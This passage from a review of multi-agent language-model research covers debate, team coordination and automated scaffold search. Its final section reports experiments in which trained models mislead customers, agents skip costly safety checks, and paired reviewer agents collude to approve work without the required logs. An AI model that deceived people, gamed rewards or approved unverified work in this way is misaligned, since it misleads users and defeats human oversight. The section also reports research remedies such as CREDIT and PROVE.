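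Choi and colleagues also tested locking an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, so that later discussion could not change it. This raised Qwen's average with five rounds of open discussion from about 71% to 83%. The method cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answer, and part of the gain comes from giving each agent several chances to be right. Two practical substitutes relied on the majority answer instead: agents either kept an answer that matched the majority or sometimes switched to the majority's answer. These raised debate to about 76%, just short of the plain vote.

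### Debate methods across models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether improving the design of debates would improve results. They ran five published debate methods, some with assigned roles or a judge, on nine benchmarks with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each method used about six model calls per question. The simplest control was one call with the instruction "Let's think step by step."

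None of the five methods significantly beat this single response in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A majority vote over step-by-step answers did even better, including at similar numbers of calls or tokens. The earlier positive results were real but were measured against a weak baseline. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a direct answer without step-by-step reasoning in 34 of 45 comparisons. Prompting explains some of the gap, because two of the five methods did not ask their agents to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved them.

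Two debate methods beat voting on the MATH benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, scoring 75.4% and 75.9% compared with 74.0%. On most benchmarks, however, methods that corrected many wrong answers also overturned many right ones, while the more cautious methods did little of either.

Disagreement alone can sway agents. In one exchange, three agents were asked what someone having fun feels. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter." No agent offered new evidence, but after reading the others' answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer.

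Zhang and colleagues propose mixing models, and drew each response at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B. With this mix, the original debate procedure averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, up from 74.3% using only GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% using only Llama. They compare the mixed result with 72.5%, the average of the two models' step-by-step scores. But a single call to GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step reasoning averages 77.0%, so a user who picked the better model would have done as well without debate. The mixed debaters were not told to reason step by step, and might have passed 77% if they had been.

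### Where coordination helps on longer tasks

A debate about a multiple-choice question leaves little for a team to divide up. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where agents search the web, edit software or use other tools over many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and prompts, in five arrangements:

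- a single agent
- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins together without comparing them or taking a vote
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs the others
- a decentralised team, in which the agents debate as equals
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct exchanges between the other agents

The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Arrangement of the best team |
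|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (company analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 | Centralised |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 34.7 | Decentralised |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 66.4 | Decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | 35.0 | Independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 51.1 | Hybrid |
| PlanCraft (planning in *Minecraft*) | 56.8 | 34.6 | Hybrid |

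The paper's headline results range from +80.8% to −70.0% relative to the single agent. The centralised team in finance had the largest gain, and independent agents in PlanCraft had the largest loss, succeeding only 17.0% of the time. Across all tasks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

Records of individual runs suggest why the tasks differ. Financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in PlanCraft takes three steps, each depending on the last: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

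Kim and colleagues say they matched the total budget, but they seem to mean the limit, not what the systems used. Judging by their figures for successes per thousand tokens, the communicating teams used roughly three to five times as many tokens as the single agent. The extra tokens make the teams' losses more striking and the finance gain harder to attribute to coordination alone.

They also fitted a statistical model to predict success from measurable features of the 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams lost more efficiency on tasks with many tools. Extra agents helped less when a single agent was already doing well, and the break-even point was a single-agent success rate of about 45%.

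The 45% figure is best taken as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on the software and command-line benchmarks, but decentralised teams gained on WorkBench, where one agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. Kim and colleagues call the 45% ceiling their most robust finding, but the result that survives both of their statistical corrections is only that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does well. They class the separate term for extra agents helping less as suggestive.

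The full statistical model explained 37% of the variation in held-out cases. A simpler one, using only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model picked the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, but these came from benchmarks also used to fit it, and its predictions of success rates on a new kind of task were much less accurate. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so each is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

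### Copying that saves work without finding more

Two papers from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether agents benefit from one another's discoveries. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, studied agents that each earn a reward for their own tasks but can watch and copy their peers. They distinguish efficient learning, which gives more performance per token, from effective learning, which beats independent learners at the same total cost. Their measure of effectiveness is

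ΔJ(C) = J(social; C) − J(solo; C)

where J is the average performance of the whole group once it has spent C tokens. The cost includes every agent's spending, so the search behind a copied discovery counts once and dividing the work among more agents gives no automatic advantage.

In the simplest experiment, ten agents choose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent may look at a peer's last choice and payoff, but deciding whom to watch uses tokens it also needs for the choice itself. A simple algorithm earned clearly more when it could watch peers, so the information was useful. None of three language models with 14 to 20 billion parameters gained a significant advantage when token use was equal. All three earned less per token, by 30% to 52%, although only the largest drop was statistically significant.

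With GPT-OSS-20B, a copied option was better than anything the agent had found alone in 93% of comparable cases, but the group crowded onto a few good options and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen3-14B agents sometimes deliberated until their tokens ran out, and completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they could not watch other agents. Reserving tokens for the choice fixed this problem, and forcing agents to try new options in some rounds reduced the crowding. Neither change gave the social groups a reliable advantage over solo groups given the same change.

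*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) found a similar weakness in a game where connected players search for good locations. Language-model agents copied their neighbours more than people or the other kinds of agent did, but their copying was the least closely linked to payoff.

Jha and colleagues then let groups of five agents write, revise and copy skill files, which are written instructions that a model reads before a task. The tasks came from IFBench, where each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. The results were:

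| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain from copying at equal cost (points) | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Share of rounds spent watching peers | 36% | 8% |
| Independent lines of discovery behind the final five skills, with copying | 1 | 2.3 |
| The same, without copying | 4.8 | 5 |

With copying, GPT-OSS used a third fewer learning tokens but was no more effective. Part of the reduction came from the rules, under which a copied skill comes with a score but a new one must be tested on 100 examples. GLM reached good skills sooner with copying, but its solo learners caught up by the end.

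Timing also mattered, because peers need time to produce something worth copying. When the researchers allowed each GLM agent exactly four looks at its peers, spreading them over the whole run gave a final score 2.4 points higher than using them all in the first ten rounds. With GLM, a controller that decided at random when to copy scored 1.6 points higher than a fully automated solo search on the same budget, so the models' own decisions about copying seem to be part of the problem.

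### Communication that finds more

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave identical agents a shared goal and a shared directory for messages, results and files. There was no orchestrator and there were no assigned roles. Their main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 small games whose rules an agent must work out by playing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on it, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely finishes a game. The share of attempts that completed every level was:

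| Agents | Communicating team | Best of the same number alone | Lone agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

On the game LP85, all 64 single-agent attempts failed, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. LP85 and one other game account for about five of the 5.8 points that separate the teams of five from independent agents. On most games, every team and every single agent failed.

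The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but matching their success with more independent agents would take about four to five times the teams' tokens. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions on two games. It never finished one of them and did far worse than the team on the other. But when five agents had to share the usual number of actions for one, the team did worse than a single agent. Communication uses some of the budget before it starts to help, and each agent needs enough left to explore.

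In another task, agents wrote programs that pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. After three hours, the best of 20 teams of three filled 94.5% of the space on average, and the best of 60 single agents filled 88.3%. Both groups used the same total agent-hours. These figures come from only the best runs, so they don't measure how often each method does this well.

The winning team's record shows that one agent proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its program was slow and the score barely moved. A second agent read the message, rebuilt the idea without looking at the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third then counted the walls of the box as contact too. In a separate 96-hour task, a team of four agents compressed a program for recognising handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best of four independent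 agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs two improvements in sequence. One agent would take one hour to find the first and five to find the second, and the other would take five hours and one. Each needs six hours alone. If they share the first improvement as soon as either finds it, they finish in two. In general, with X(i, j) as the time agent i needs for stage j,

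time for the best independent agent = the smallest, over agents, of the sum of X(i, j) over stages

time for the team = the sum, over stages, of the smallest X(i, j)

The second can never exceed the first, and with only one stage they are equal. The model assumes that agents can recognise an improvement, pass it on without using any of the budget, and then continue with different searches. If they all pursue the same idea, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

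A test on Terminal-Bench is consistent with this account. The official grader runs only after the work is finished, so agents often cannot tell whether a partial solution is an improvement. Teams of two solved 60.7% of the tasks, compared with 52.5% for one agent and 62.4% for the better of two independent attempts. The last comparison slightly favours the independent agents, because the grader picks the better of their two results, while the team submits only one.

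### Why the two results differ

Park and colleagues judge a team by its best result, so one agent's breakthrough is enough for a high score. Jha and colleagues average over all the agents and ask whether the group is better off, given the total budget it used. A group that loses variety but occasionally makes a great discovery could therefore look good by the first measure and ordinary by the second.

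The tasks also differ in how much agents can build on a discovery. The 25 options in the payoff game never improve, and an algorithm working alone nearly finds the best of them by the end. Skill files can improve, but GLM's solo learners caught up within 49 rounds. The packing programs and the digit recogniser kept improving long after single agents had stalled, and each advance gave the next agent a better starting point.

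Reliable feedback cannot be the whole explanation, because Jha and colleagues' agents also saw scores for what they copied. The rules for copying may matter more. Jha and colleagues let each agent decide whether to copy, and most groups ended up with descendants of one or two early ideas. Park and colleagues instructed their agents to claim distinct approaches, to adopt a peer's method only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep at least one variation of their own. These agents had no assigned jobs, but people had designed much of their scientific method. Park and colleagues used the same rules throughout, so their experiments cannot separate the value of communication from that of the rules.

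## Searching for a team structure while the models stay fixed

Park and colleagues gave every team the same hand-written rules for sharing discoveries, and other rules might have worked better. Software can search for better rules while the models' weights stay fixed. It generates a scaffold, tests it on sample tasks, keeps what works and repeats the process. This approach falls between designing a team by hand and training its members. It needs only ordinary access to the models, but people still decide which parts of the scaffold the software may change and how to score the results.

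### Agents written as code

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the approach its name. In its system, Meta Agent Search, a language model reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new design, writes it as a Python program and revises it twice. The software then scores the program on sample questions and adds it to the archive. A program can call a model many times in different roles, so one design may be a whole team.

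GPT-4 designed the programs, and GPT-3.5 answered the questions. After 30 rounds, the search had produced a program that scored 53.4% on multilingual mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed method, a debate. The gain on graduate-level science questions was three points, which is within the margin of error.

In *AFlow*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) searched a tree whose nodes are complete workflows. In each of up to 20 rounds, the software picks a promising workflow, a model changes a prompt or a step, and the software runs the new version five times on sample problems. The software also records which changes to each workflow helped and which did not. Across six benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.3 with the resulting workflows, compared with 76.0 when it took a vote over five step-by-step answers. In the same comparison, Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2,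 which was lower than the 72.8 for a single direct answer.

Later work casts doubt on how much such a search learns. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) compared designers that saw different parts of the archive. The best program averaged 52.2% on new questions when the designer saw all its earlier designs, and 55.9% when it saw only the seven hand-written programs it had started from. Seeing its own earlier designs apparently made the designer's results worse.

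El and colleagues also calculated when a search pays for itself. If the search costs D, each question then costs c, and a share a of the answers is correct, then over n questions

cost per correct answer = (D + n × c) / (n × a)

As n grows, this falls toward c/a. On two of four benchmarks, the designed programs became cheaper per correct answer than the hand-written ones after about 15,000 questions. On the other two they never did, because they cost more to run and were not accurate enough to make up for it.

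A workflow found by search may not need several agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that if every agent runs the same model, one agent can play all the roles in turn within a single conversation. If each step depends only on a history that every agent can see, and the tools behave predictably, the model receives the same instructions and text at every step either way, so its outputs follow the same probabilities. The single agent also costs less to run, because the shared history does not have to be processed again for each role. In tests ranging from coding to travel planning, it performed about as well as the workflows it imitated. The argument does not cover agents with private information or teams that mix different models.

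### How SAT revises its teamwork

Pappu and colleagues used mixed teams in Self-Organizing Agent Teams (SAT), released in September 2026. Their mathematics team consisted of o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They avoided stronger models because those would have left little room for improvement on several tests.

SAT searches for teamwork strategies, which are plans for a conversation. A strategy contains:

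- a list of phases, each with its participants, number of rounds and instructions
- a choice, for each phase, of whether members who did not take part receive a summary
- a statement of norms for the whole team
- a lasting role for each member, where one is useful

In one learned strategy, the members first state what they agree on and identify the weakest step in their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 then looks for a missing case or an error, and the other two may reply only with mathematical evidence. Finally, all three decide whether the answer still holds. The strategy does not mention any particular problem, so the team can use it on new ones.

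The search begins with an ordinary debate of two rounds and a vote. It uses 15 training problems from the 2024 AIME competition. For each one, the following steps run six times:

1. One member, o3-mini, reads the earlier strategies, transcripts and results. It picks a strategy to build on and proposes up to three revisions.
2. The whole team tries each revision on the problem.
3. If a revision solves the problem, the team also tries it on five other training problems. The results go into the record for the next round.

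This allows up to 15 × 6 × 3 = 270 revisions. A separate copy of o3-mini screens out any that contain answers or hints about specific problems. The software then selects ten strategies that complement one another on the training problems, and this bank does not change afterward.

A second team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, learned its own bank from 25 graduate-level science questions. In one revision, Gemini concluded that the discussion was losing individual members' well-supported claims, and it made one member an auditor to bring them back. Gemini chose itself for this role, although the transcripts did not identify the models.

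On a new problem, the team runs all ten strategies, and each produces an answer with a short justification. One member then acts as judge. It checks the justifications for specific errors, without solving the problem itself, and picks an answer.

### What the SAT teams gained

The average scores, in percent, were:

| Method | Mathematics and physics (5 tests) | Knowledge and logic (3 tests) |
|---|---|---|
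| Best member alone | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Starting strategy, run once | 54.1 | 69.6 |
| Three copies of one model, learned strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| One model playing every role, similar budget | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| SAT | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Perfect selector among independent answers | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| At least one SAT candidate correct | 75.2 | 87.9 |

In mathematics and physics, SAT beat its best member by 17.9 points. In a fairer comparison, it beat a single o3-mini that played every role in every phase of the same strategies, on about the same total budget, by 8.0 points. That lead was 17.5 points on the 2025 AIME but zero on HMMT, a student competition run by Harvard and MIT. The single o3-mini also did slightly better than three copies of o3-mini exchanging messages, so the team's advantage seems to depend on combining different models.

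SAT also beat the routing oracle, a perfect selector. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the members' interaction produced solutions that none of them had found alone. But the selector appears to have only one answer from each member, whereas SAT runs ten conversations about every problem. If each of the three members had a 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one of three independent answers would be right 27% of the time, and at least one of 30 would be right 96% of the time. Comparing SAT with a selector that had as many attempts would be a stricter test.

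The value of the learned strategies is also uncertain. The starting strategy scored 12.6 points less than SAT, but the team ran it only once per problem. Pappu and colleagues do not report results for ten runs of the starting strategy with the same judge, so part of the gap may come from SAT having more candidates to choose from.

### A problem that no member solved alone

A transcript from the February 2026 HMMT shows the kind of interaction that Pappu and colleagues have in mind. All three members first gave wrong answers to a problem that comes down to counting the divisors of a large number. During the discussion, o3-mini found a quantity that never changes in the process the problem describes, and used it to factor the number as

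2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23

To count the divisors, one adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results. o3-mini counted five primes with an exponent of 1, which would give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 1,920. DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count to six, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 3,840. Claude Sonnet 4 checked the exponents again, and o3-mini wrote up the correct answer.

One model produced the hard part of the solution, and the correction was a simple recount. A single model might have caught the error by checking its own work. Across all of HMMT, o3-mini playing every role scored 39.4%, the same as the team.

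### Recognising the right answer

The second team had a different problem. At least one of its ten candidates was right 87.9% of the time, but the judge's final choice was right only 72.8% of the time. This left the team 6.8 points below its perfect selector and only 0.7 points above Gemini working through the strategies alone.

Pappu and colleagues suspected that teams gain most when a correct solution is easy to recognise. They showed ten outside models pairs of justifications written by the teams, one leading to a right answer and one to a wrong answer, and asked which was better. The models chose correctly 68.7% of the time on the 2026 AIME, where SAT gained 29.0 points over its best member. On the physics test they chose correctly only 42.3% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, and SAT gained 6.1 points. Over all eight tests, recognisability and gain had a rank correlation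 of 0.90.

The link is plausible, but this measure of recognisability is weak. On the other six tests, the outside models were right between 51.7% and 55.9% of the time, so much of the ranking depends on small differences between results near chance. Most of the judges were also small or old models, which may miss differences that a stronger judge would detect.

### Changing the team during the work

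SAT's strategies stay frozen once the search ends, but the work in a long project changes. In *Evolving Agent Teams*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) have a supervisor, a Claude agent, reorganise the team to match. The supervisor reviews progress, diagnoses why it has stalled and designs the next team. It can change the roles, the way agents coordinate and the records they keep. *EvoTeam* (2026) applies a related idea to a series of tasks. It keeps a library of teams and revises their members, rules and skills after each run.

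Cao and colleagues tested their system mainly on GPU kernels, short programs that run on graphics chips. In their most detailed example, the goal was to match an expert-written kernel used to run language models. The first agent gave up on the chip's fastest instructions when they proved difficult, so the supervisor added a "Disciplinarian" to block code that avoided them. When three successive teams got stuck on the same part, the supervisor assigned that part to a separate debugger and let another agent improve the rest. This raised the kernel's speed from 0.34 to 0.49 times the expert's. The supervisor later found that three teams had ignored a useful recommendation because it was buried in an earlier team's report, so it had an agent combine all the findings into one document and told future teams to read it.

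On the same budget, the evolving team's kernel ran at about 0.74 times the speed of the expert's, and a single Claude agent's ran at 0.51 times. With more spending and over 100 different teams, the system produced a kernel about 1.2 times as fast as the expert's.

A fixed team of four specialists also fell short of the evolving team. Cao and colleagues report its speed as 0.31 times the expert's in their detailed results but 55% in their introduction, so it is unclear whether it did worse than the single agent or slightly better. They ran it only once, with a newer version of Claude than the evolving team used. In one delay they describe, the team's hardware researcher knew how the data had to be arranged in memory, but its programmer had written code that arranged them differently. The two agents exchanged messages and agreed on other details, but neither compared the code with the requirement.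 A single agent with both in its context would probably have noticed the mismatch.

Two further comparisons with a single agent gave mixed results. On an AMD chip, after each had spent $300, the evolving team's kernel was 2.13 times as fast as the baseline and the single agent's was 1.65 times as fast. In a task that began with software the team had already optimised, the team achieved a 5.6% improvement after spending $200, and the single agent achieved 4.7% for the same amount. Working in parallel saved the team time on this task. After 20 hours, the single agent had spent only its $200, while the team had spent $509 and reached 8.3%.

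These comparisons do not isolate the value of having a team, because some of the supervisor's most useful changes were to the notes and some of its "teams" had one member. Cao and colleagues do not report a run in which a supervisor reviewed the work and maintained the notes but always used a single worker. They also ran each main setting only twice and reported the better result.

### Improving a scaffold and benefiting from it

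A harness is the software and configuration around a model, including its prompts, memory and tools. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) suggests calling a system "self-improving" only if a comparison shows a gain, because a system can keep revising itself without getting better. A gain could come from good revisions or from a model that makes good use of them. To separate the two, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model solve tasks and another revise the harness, then tried different combinations (*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*). The agents worked alone, so the results apply only indirectly to teams.

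The choice of model to write the revisions made little difference. On each of three benchmarks, the average gains from the best and worst of seven updaters differed by at most 3.1 points. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, was the best updater on one benchmark, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. However, two of the three models that tried out the revisions were already strong and usually gained only a few points, so the updaters had little room to differ.

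The model using the revisions mattered more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the results were:

| Model solving the tasks | Before revisions (%) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 | 2.6 |

Models in the middle gained most. Strong models already solved most of the tasks they could, and the weakest often failed to use the help. On SkillsBench, where agents can load skill files, Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its attempts and followed it in 14% of those. Opus loaded one in 96% of its attempts and followed it in 76% of those. Both models gained 5.8 points, however, so SkillsBench fits the pattern less well.

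### What the search cannot change

Each of these systems searches only the part of the framework that its designers opened up.

| System | What the search changes | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | The program that calls the models | Supporting code, hand-designed starting programs, the score |
| AFlow | Prompts, steps and the code that connects them | The model, output formats, a set of ready-made operations |
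| SAT | Phases, participants, roles and norms | The three members, the conversation format, the starting debate, the judge's rules |
| Evolving Agent Teams | Roles, coordination and shared records | The supervisor's prompt, the task, the speed measurement |

AFlow's ready-made operations, such as reviewing an answer or voting among several, are human ideas about organisation. When Zhang and colleagues removed them in a test on school mathematics, AFlow produced a form of voting on its own and scored 93.1%, compared with 93.5% with the operations. But GPT-4o-mini scores 92.7% on that benchmark by answering directly, so the test could show little about what the operations contribute. *A²Flow* (2025) aims to replace them with operations that adapt to the task.

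In SAT, the part that the search could not change may limit the results most. That part includes the judge's instructions, and the second team generated a right answer 15 points more often than it chose one. The instructions also reintroduce a form of voting, because the judge must pick the most common answer among the justifications in which it finds no error. In Evolving Agent Teams, the limits set by the designers were less rigid. On the AMD task, the team found that the official tests missed a certain kind of bug, and it added a stricter check of its own.

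### Changing the model

A structure found with one model often helps another, but it may no longer be the best choice. Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to search for programs that solve small visual puzzles, then ran the top three with other models. The top program scored 13.7% with GPT-3.5 and 38.7% with Claude Sonnet, but Sonnet scored 39.3% with a simple hand-designed method in which it revises its own answers. The third-ranked program went from 12.7% with GPT-3.5 to 48.3% with Sonnet. They suggest that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback to improve an answer, while stronger models did better with simpler feedback and more revision.

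Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect on a set of 131 programming problems. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.7% with a workflow found using GPT-4o-mini and 90.8% with one found using DeepSeek-V2.5. The difference is about five problems, but the second workflow did worse than a plain vote, which solved 91.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both workflows beat a vote by at most two problems.

Pappu and colleagues showed that SAT's strategies work on new tests, including when transferred from mathematics to physics, but they did not try them with a different mixed team. Some of the strategies are tailored to the current members. Under one, the team gives less weight to DeepSeek-V3 if its reasoning keeps diverging from that of the other two members. If a stronger model replaced DeepSeek-V3 and disagreed because it was right, the rule would reduce its influence too.

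## Unwanted behaviour in experiments on interacting models

Interaction can also teach models unwanted behaviour. Many of the s³ agents stopped sharing their numbers when they were rewarded individually. In other controlled experiments, models misled customers, approved work without the required evidence and copied a teammate's cheating.

Some of this behaviour comes from training, which changes a model's weights, so the behaviour appears wherever people use the model. The rest comes from context, such as a record of what teammates have done, and a fresh copy of the model without that record behaves normally. Clearing an agent's memory can therefore fix problems caused by context, but not those caused by training.

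### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to win over customers, voters or social media users. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real products. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check them against the product descriptions. The model then learned to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred and the reasoning behind it. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the customers' comments.

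The election task used candidates' biographies, and the social media task used news articles. After training, each model competed with its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o looked for misleading content. The results for the second version were:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
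| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, a post based on a news report of at least 78 deaths gave the number as 80. The prompts had instructed the models to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

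The paper reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Its abstract also reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deception, but these two figures come from different versions of the training.

Gains and harms did not always occur together. With the simpler training, Qwen won almost no extra customers, yet its misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. The only comparison is with the untrained model, so some of the harm could be a side effect of fine-tuning a model on its own writing. A control trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to show how much. The gain in persuasiveness does seem real, since people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou call for better incentives but did not test a reward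 that penalises false claims.

### Checks that benefit someone else

Economists speak of moral hazard in teams when members bear the burden of effort that is hard to observe and mostly benefits others. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns this into a text game for two agents. Each agent must choose the best safe option in its own case, but one option is secretly unsafe, and only its partner can find out which. The partner can either pay to check and then post a warning, or answer an easy question for its own reward.

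In one experiment, a script controlled the partner so that the team succeeded only if the model checked. Success was worth 1 point in total, the easy question was worth 0.35 and a check cost k. If the model's share of the team's point is α, checking pays for the model only when

α > 0.35 + k

Suppose the penalty for a check is 0.20. The team gains 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, but a model that receives half the credit gains 0.50 and gives up 0.55.

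GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share of the credit was just below this threshold and always checked when it was just above. Nemotron-3 Ultra did almost the same. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 14.8% of the time just below the threshold. Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of decisions where checking reduced its own payoff, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. Nobody had trained the models to neglect checks. Sol and Nemotron followed their payoffs, and a larger share of the credit was enough to make them check.

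Optimising prompts for the team's success can also remove the checks. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own prompts to raise a score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, and the new prompts instructed agents to take the next best. When Malenfant removed that pattern, the team succeeded 12.5% of the time with the new prompts and 89.1% with the original ones. When he reversed it, the team never succeeded with the new prompts and always succeeded with the original ones.

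His alternative, CREDIT, changes what the optimiser rewards. It creates four versions of each problem that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can solve them all. A check earns credit only if, in every version, it beats the best alternative without a check. A check that raises the score by 0.4 in three versions but lowers it by 0.1 in the fourth earns nothing. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus checked, warned and used the warnings at or near the maximum rate, even when the pattern changed. The smaller open-weight models still often failed to use the information.

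### Approving work without the evidence

Agents that review each other's work can come to approve it without seeing it. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied this in a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had introduced earlier that year. Over ten episodes, two agents each solve a task, exchange short messages and then accept or reject the other's answer. The rule allows them to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule always has to reject.

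The feedback, however, gives a verdict 10 points for matching whether the answer was correct, regardless of the evidence. Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting every answer blindly earned an average of 8.7 points per verdict, while following the rule earned 1.3. After the feedback marked several of its rejections as wrong, one agent wrote in its private notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and began to accept.

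Luo and colleagues call it collusion when both agents accept without the log, whether or not they agreed to do so. With the untrained Qwen model, collusion never happened in the first episode but happened in 65.0% of episodes overall. Across the ten models in the original study, the rate on the same tasks ranged from 14.0% to 85.0%.

This behaviour comes from context, and Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what keeps it going. He saved 45 game histories at the point where a pair had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each one with a single change. The share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log was:

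| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| An unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| No rewards, and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one agent was replaced and no rewards were given, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the new agent never did. If the rewards continued, the new agent often learned to accept unverified work too. The most practical remedy was to let the agents send complete logs. The agents began reading the logs at once and rejected deliberately faulty work in all but 2 of 135 cases.

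Luo and colleagues instead trained the model to follow the rule while keeping its memory and the misleading feedback. An obvious approach would be to add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If the partner is right with probability p, rejecting without evidence pays better only when

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

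For p = 0.87 the penalty has to exceed about 11, and for p = 0.95 it has to exceed 36. The more reliable the partner, the harsher the penalty must be. PROVE avoids this problem by making the training reward depend on whether the log arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, correct work | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, faulty work | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

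A program checks whether the log arrived. Training compares each verdict with those at the same point in other attempts, so an agent gets credit for a proper rejection even if the rest of the game went badly. In ten-episode games with new tasks, the rate of mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0% after 192 training games of six episodes each.

The agents' success rate on their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% before training to 86.5% after. This depended on a separate reward for solving those tasks. After four rounds of training, a version without that reward solved 80.8%, while the full method solved 86.7%. The model also didn't simply learn to reject everything, since it accepted 92.3% of the time when the rules allowed longer messages and the complete log arrived, about the same as before training.

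The change also persisted when a trained agent had an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position, while its partner's behaviour changed little. The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong but seldom acted on it.

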